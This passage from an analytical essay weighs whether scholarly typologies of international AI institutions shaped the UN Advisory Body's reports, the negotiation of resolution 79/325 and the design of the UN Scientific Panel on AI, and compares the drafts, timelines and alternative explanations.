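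| Sharing data, computing power and talent | Distribution of benefits and access | Capacity development network and global fund |
| Monitoring risks and responding to emergencies | Stabilization and emergency response | None, though governments could share incidents at the dialogue |
| Compliance and accountability | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | None |

The members also listed 15 subfunctions, some with names close to those in the seven-model typology. "Stabilization and response" is nearly the name of its fifth model, and "access to benefits" is much like its seventh. Both phrases are fairly ordinary, and the first could have come from the Financial Stability Board, which the members had also studied. The wording shows only that someone involved could plausibly have read the seven-model review.

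The four-model typology fits less well. None of the 15 subfunctions is AI safety research, the purpose of Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project. The Advisory Body did propose joint research and development, but to benefit people without AI tools or expertise. It cited CERN as a precedent for pooling resources to meet the UN's development goals. If the members had worked closely from the four-model typology, they would probably have kept the Safety Project or explained why they left it out.

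Other researchers tried to influence the Advisory Body more directly. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper from September 2023, was openly intended to frame the body's agenda. Its main recommendation was that the UN concentrate on foundation models, the large systems that developers adapt for many uses. The Advisory Body, which began meeting soon afterwards, did not accept this recommendation and covered AI of every kind.

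### One word with a clear origin

The strongest trace of an outside idea in the interim report is the unusual term "techno-prudential model". The members suggested such a model to protect global stability from AI, similar to the macroprudential rules that central banks use to protect the financial system as a whole. In August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had called for "technoprudentialism" in a *Foreign Affairs* essay and made the same comparison with finance. Bremmer, a political scientist, then joined the Advisory Body and became one of the two rapporteurs for its final report.

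An unusual word and a shared author make a good case that the earlier essay had influence. But the essay was a proposal, not a typology. The seven-model review had only classified the essay's idea for a Geotechnology Stability Board, and Bremmer could take that idea to the UN himself without the review.

The Advisory Body did not recommend a stability board in 2024, and governments have not created one. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay also proposed a scientific body like the IPCC, and governments did create one. But many other people had proposed an IPCC for AI, so Bremmer's presence on the Advisory Body is much weaker evidence of where the Panel came from.

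### Seven recommendations and a crowded debate

Before their final report, the members held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and took part in more than 40 meetings with governments and others, according to the United Nations. Because so many people gave advice, it is hard to attribute a recommendation to any one of them.

The final report contained the six recommendations in the table and a seventh for an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support them. The Advisory Body declined to recommend an agency with enforcement powers. It had heard in the consultations that states would first have to accept treaty obligations that such an agency could enforce.

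The Advisory Body's members also warned against spending too much effort on "which institutional analogue is most suitable". They preferred to start with the functions that governance requires, as Ho and colleagues had done. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because by 2024 many people had tired of arguing about whether AI needed an IAEA or a CERN. Microsoft, for example, invited experts on existing institutions to a workshop and then published their case studies as lessons for governing AI. Natasha Crampton, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, was a member of the Advisory Body.

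The final report also describes the AI office as part of a "regime complex", a term the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had used six months earlier. The Advisory Body may have taken the term from the Carnegie paper, which discussed the body's interim report. But political scientists had been using it for about twenty years, so members or their advisers could have known it already.

### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

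The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating the Panel and the Dialogue. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so the final report came too late to have prompted that commitment. The interim report could have contributed to it. More likely, the diplomats and the Advisory Body were developing the same ideas in parallel while in frequent contact.

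The Compact left the details to a separate negotiation. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead it, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reported. They issued a first draft in March 2025 and four revisions by mid-July. Delegates met nine times between April and June to go through the drafts, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

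| Feature | Advisory Body, 2024 | Drafts, 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50 experts in a personal capacity | 20 experts, plus a second body of 40 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Kept |
| Choice of members | Governments nominate some people, and others put themselves forward | An appointment committee, with ten members whom governments nominate | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints | Changed |
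| Panel's reports | Annual report, quarterly digests and special reports | Briefs whenever the Panel thinks them necessary | Annual report and optional briefs | Quarterly digests dropped |
| Governments' oversight of the Panel | Secretary-General reviews its term | A "Plenary on AI" that meets twice a year | Briefings to the General Assembly, which can review the Panel | Plenary dropped |
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Alternate between Geneva and New York | Once a year, first in Geneva and then in New York | Changed |
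| Further negotiation | None | A separate resolution on AI governance | Consultations on "common understandings" | Weakened |
| Staff | New AI office | A secretariat | Existing UN offices share the work | AI office dropped |

Neither typology offers much guidance on most of these points. Ho and colleagues discussed how to protect experts from national interests, but not whether a UN committee should have ten members nominated by governments. The drafts show delegates and the two ambassadors trying one arrangement after another.

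The first draft divided the Panel into two groups (Hi-Network, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025) and asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat (CADE, *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*). The first revision added a Plenary that would have discussed the Panel's work, given the Panel input and chosen the place and date of each Dialogue (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*). The Plenary would have made the Panel considerably more like the IPCC, whose member governments also meet in plenary, but negotiators dropped it.

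The two ambassadors explained in a letter (United Nations, 2025) that they had put together the second revision using edits proposed by member states, and had added "bridging proposals" of their own where governments disagreed. This is direct evidence of bargaining, and it is much stronger than any evidence linking the resolution to a typology.

The third revision added open-source software, open data and open models to the Dialogue's subjects and provided for a separate resolution on AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The fourth revision dropped the plan for a separate resolution just over three weeks later, and this was its main substantive change, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

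Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, sent out the fourth revision of the text on 17 July and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Under this "silence procedure", a government that does not object counts as agreeing. The Assembly adopted a final text by consensus on 26 August. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, describes the months of negotiation as difficult.

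Before the drafting began, the Advisory Body had also dropped the idea of arrangements with companies for access to information. In 2023 it wanted its scientific function to include them, but it left them out of the mandate of the panel it recommended in 2024. This was a serious loss, because companies hold much of the evidence the Panel needs.

### Six to twelve months on paper

The interim report also gave a possible timeframe for setting up each subfunction:

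- 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, scanning the horizon for risks, and regular meetings on policy
- 12 to 24 months for capacity-building, joint research and standards
- 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms
- more than 36 months for enforcement, emergency response and verification

The UN Panel published its first report in July 2026, 30 months after the Advisory Body's interim report. The Advisory Body's estimate of 6 to 12 months was for setting up the function, not for producing a report, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the estimate was far too optimistic. The interim report's table also defines "scientific assessment", rather oddly, as a review of AI policies every six months. The Panel's work is closer to horizon-scanning, for which the estimate was also 6 to 12 months.

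The estimate looks better if measured from when governments agreed to create the Panel. They took eleven months to get from the Compact to resolution 79/325, which is just within the range. But the Panel had no members for almost another six months, so it couldn't begin any assessments. The Advisory Body seems to have estimated the time needed to draft the rules about right, but underestimated the time needed for the steps before and after.

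The Advisory Body predicted the order of the steps more accurately than how long each would take. Governments began with experts and meetings, have been slow to pay for capacity-building, and have not taken up enforcement. This suggests that the Advisory Body understood what states would accept. It is not evidence that states were following a plan, since any experienced diplomat could have predicted that they would agree to discussion more readily than to inspection.

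### The Panel as a copy of the Advisory Body

The UN Panel looks more like the Advisory Body than like any model in the typologies. The Advisory Body had 39 members and the Panel has 40. In both cases, the members served in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 people, taking region and gender into account. The likeness was intentional, at least at first. The Advisory Body recommended selecting the panel by a method "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established".

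This helps explain the Panel's independence from governments, which the IPCC precedent cannot explain. If governments had copied the IPCC, they would have become the Panel's members and approved its summaries line by line. The Panel's independence fits Ho and colleagues' concern about politics distorting the science, but the UN already had a working example of an independent expert group within its own organization, so the idea did not have to come from a paper.

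The Panel's disclaimer contains a mistaken phrase, "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", that also appears in the Advisory Body's reports of 2023 and 2024. Whoever drafted the Panel's statement almost certainly copied it from one of those reports. This is a minor borrowing and does not show how the Panel got its powers, but nothing comparable connects the Panel with either typology.

### What Yoshua Bengio brought with him

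The four-model typology had eleven authors, none of whom sat on the Advisory Body. The closest known contact was on 14 February 2024, when the Body held a consultation with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The Body held dozens of other consultations that year, so this one shows only that Bengio's colleagues had a chance to pass on the paper's ideas.

Bengio has co-chaired the Panel since 2026, which was too late for him to shape its rules in that role. But he may have influenced the working methods that the resolution left to the members, such as how they divide up subjects and handle disagreement.

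Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the four-model typology with Ho and colleagues, was well placed to apply its ideas to the International AI Safety Report, which he has chaired from the start. Their paper had warned that national interests could shape an expert body's findings. Four months after it came out, governments at Bletchley Park asked for the Safety Report, on which their nominees can advise but have no veto. Of all the bodies, this is the one whose design most likely drew on an idea from the typology.

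The evidence that the 2023 paper influenced the Safety Report is still not strong. The British government commissioned the report and wanted an interim version within six months, which left little time for governments to approve the text line by line. Even before he co-wrote the paper, Bengio may have concluded from the IPCC's experience that governments should not approve the text. His views would then explain both the paper and the Safety Report, and the paper might have had no effect.

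The Safety Report influenced the UN's plans. In its final report, the Advisory Body recommended that the new panel build on the Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned, and cited the interim version in a footnote. In the passage on the panel's design, it also named the IPCC and other existing scientific bodies as precedents, but mentioned neither typology. The Advisory Body seems to have learned more from existing institutions than from the models scholars proposed.

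### The Network and the OECD framework

There is less reason to suspect that the typologies influenced the other two bodies. The OECD's reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in May 2023, before either typology existed. Ho and colleagues listed the G7 among the efforts already under way, so at that stage the G7 influenced the paper rather than the reverse. G7 ministers asked the OECD for monitoring tools in March 2024, after both typologies had appeared, so they could have taken the idea of self-reporting from scholars. But the scholars had discussed reports by states, and the G7 already had a code addressed to companies, so reports by companies were the natural next step.

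The idea for the Network may have come from the UN. The Advisory Body suggested linking safety institutes five months before governments signed the Seoul statement, because countries might otherwise develop competing frameworks. But officials had just set up similar institutes in several countries, and they probably didn't need the UN to suggest linking them. Neither typology had a model for a network of national testing bodies.

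The typologies' influence on either body therefore remains unproven. A citation of them in the bodies' founding papers or the officials' correspondence would considerably strengthen the case for influence, but what is known of the bodies' origins can be explained without it.

### Simpler explanations

The Panel would probably exist even if nobody had written a typology. Canada and France had already planned a panel on AI in 2018, with the IPCC in mind. The IPCC is the first example many officials think of when they want scientific advice on a global problem. These precedents explain why governments wanted a scientific panel, but not why they gave it this form. The drafts of resolution 79/325 and the example of the Advisory Body explain much of that.

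Cost explains much of what governments left out. The Advisory Body recommended a panel of volunteers and meetings alongside existing UN events. It also recommended a global fund, and estimated that building AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. Governments quickly agreed to the panel and the meetings, but only asked for ideas on how to finance capacity-building. When designing the AI office, the Advisory Body's members had tried to be realistic about what the UN could achieve within a year.

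If the scholars' arguments had driven the choice, the results should look somewhat different. Ho and colleagues saw a Commission on Frontier AI and an AI Safety Project as an obvious pair. Governments adopted something close to the Commission but never seriously discussed the Project at the UN. Whatever the papers recommended, governments chose what cost little money and left their own powers intact.

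A fair objection to this approach is that it makes influence too hard to find. UN resolutions cite earlier resolutions rather than academic papers, so the lack of a citation in resolution 79/325 is almost no evidence against influence. A diplomat who heard a scholar's idea at a workshop might use it years later without remembering where it came from. Typologies are especially likely to influence people this way because they mainly provide a vocabulary and a list of options. The interim report's list of functions may well have come partly from them.

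On the available evidence, the typologies may have helped the Advisory Body organize its thinking in late 2023, but the outcome depended on states, budgets and existing institutions. Such help would be a real contribution, though a smaller one than shaping the designs. The UN could settle part of the question by publishing the survey of research behind the interim report, which would show whether the typologies were among the work available to members.
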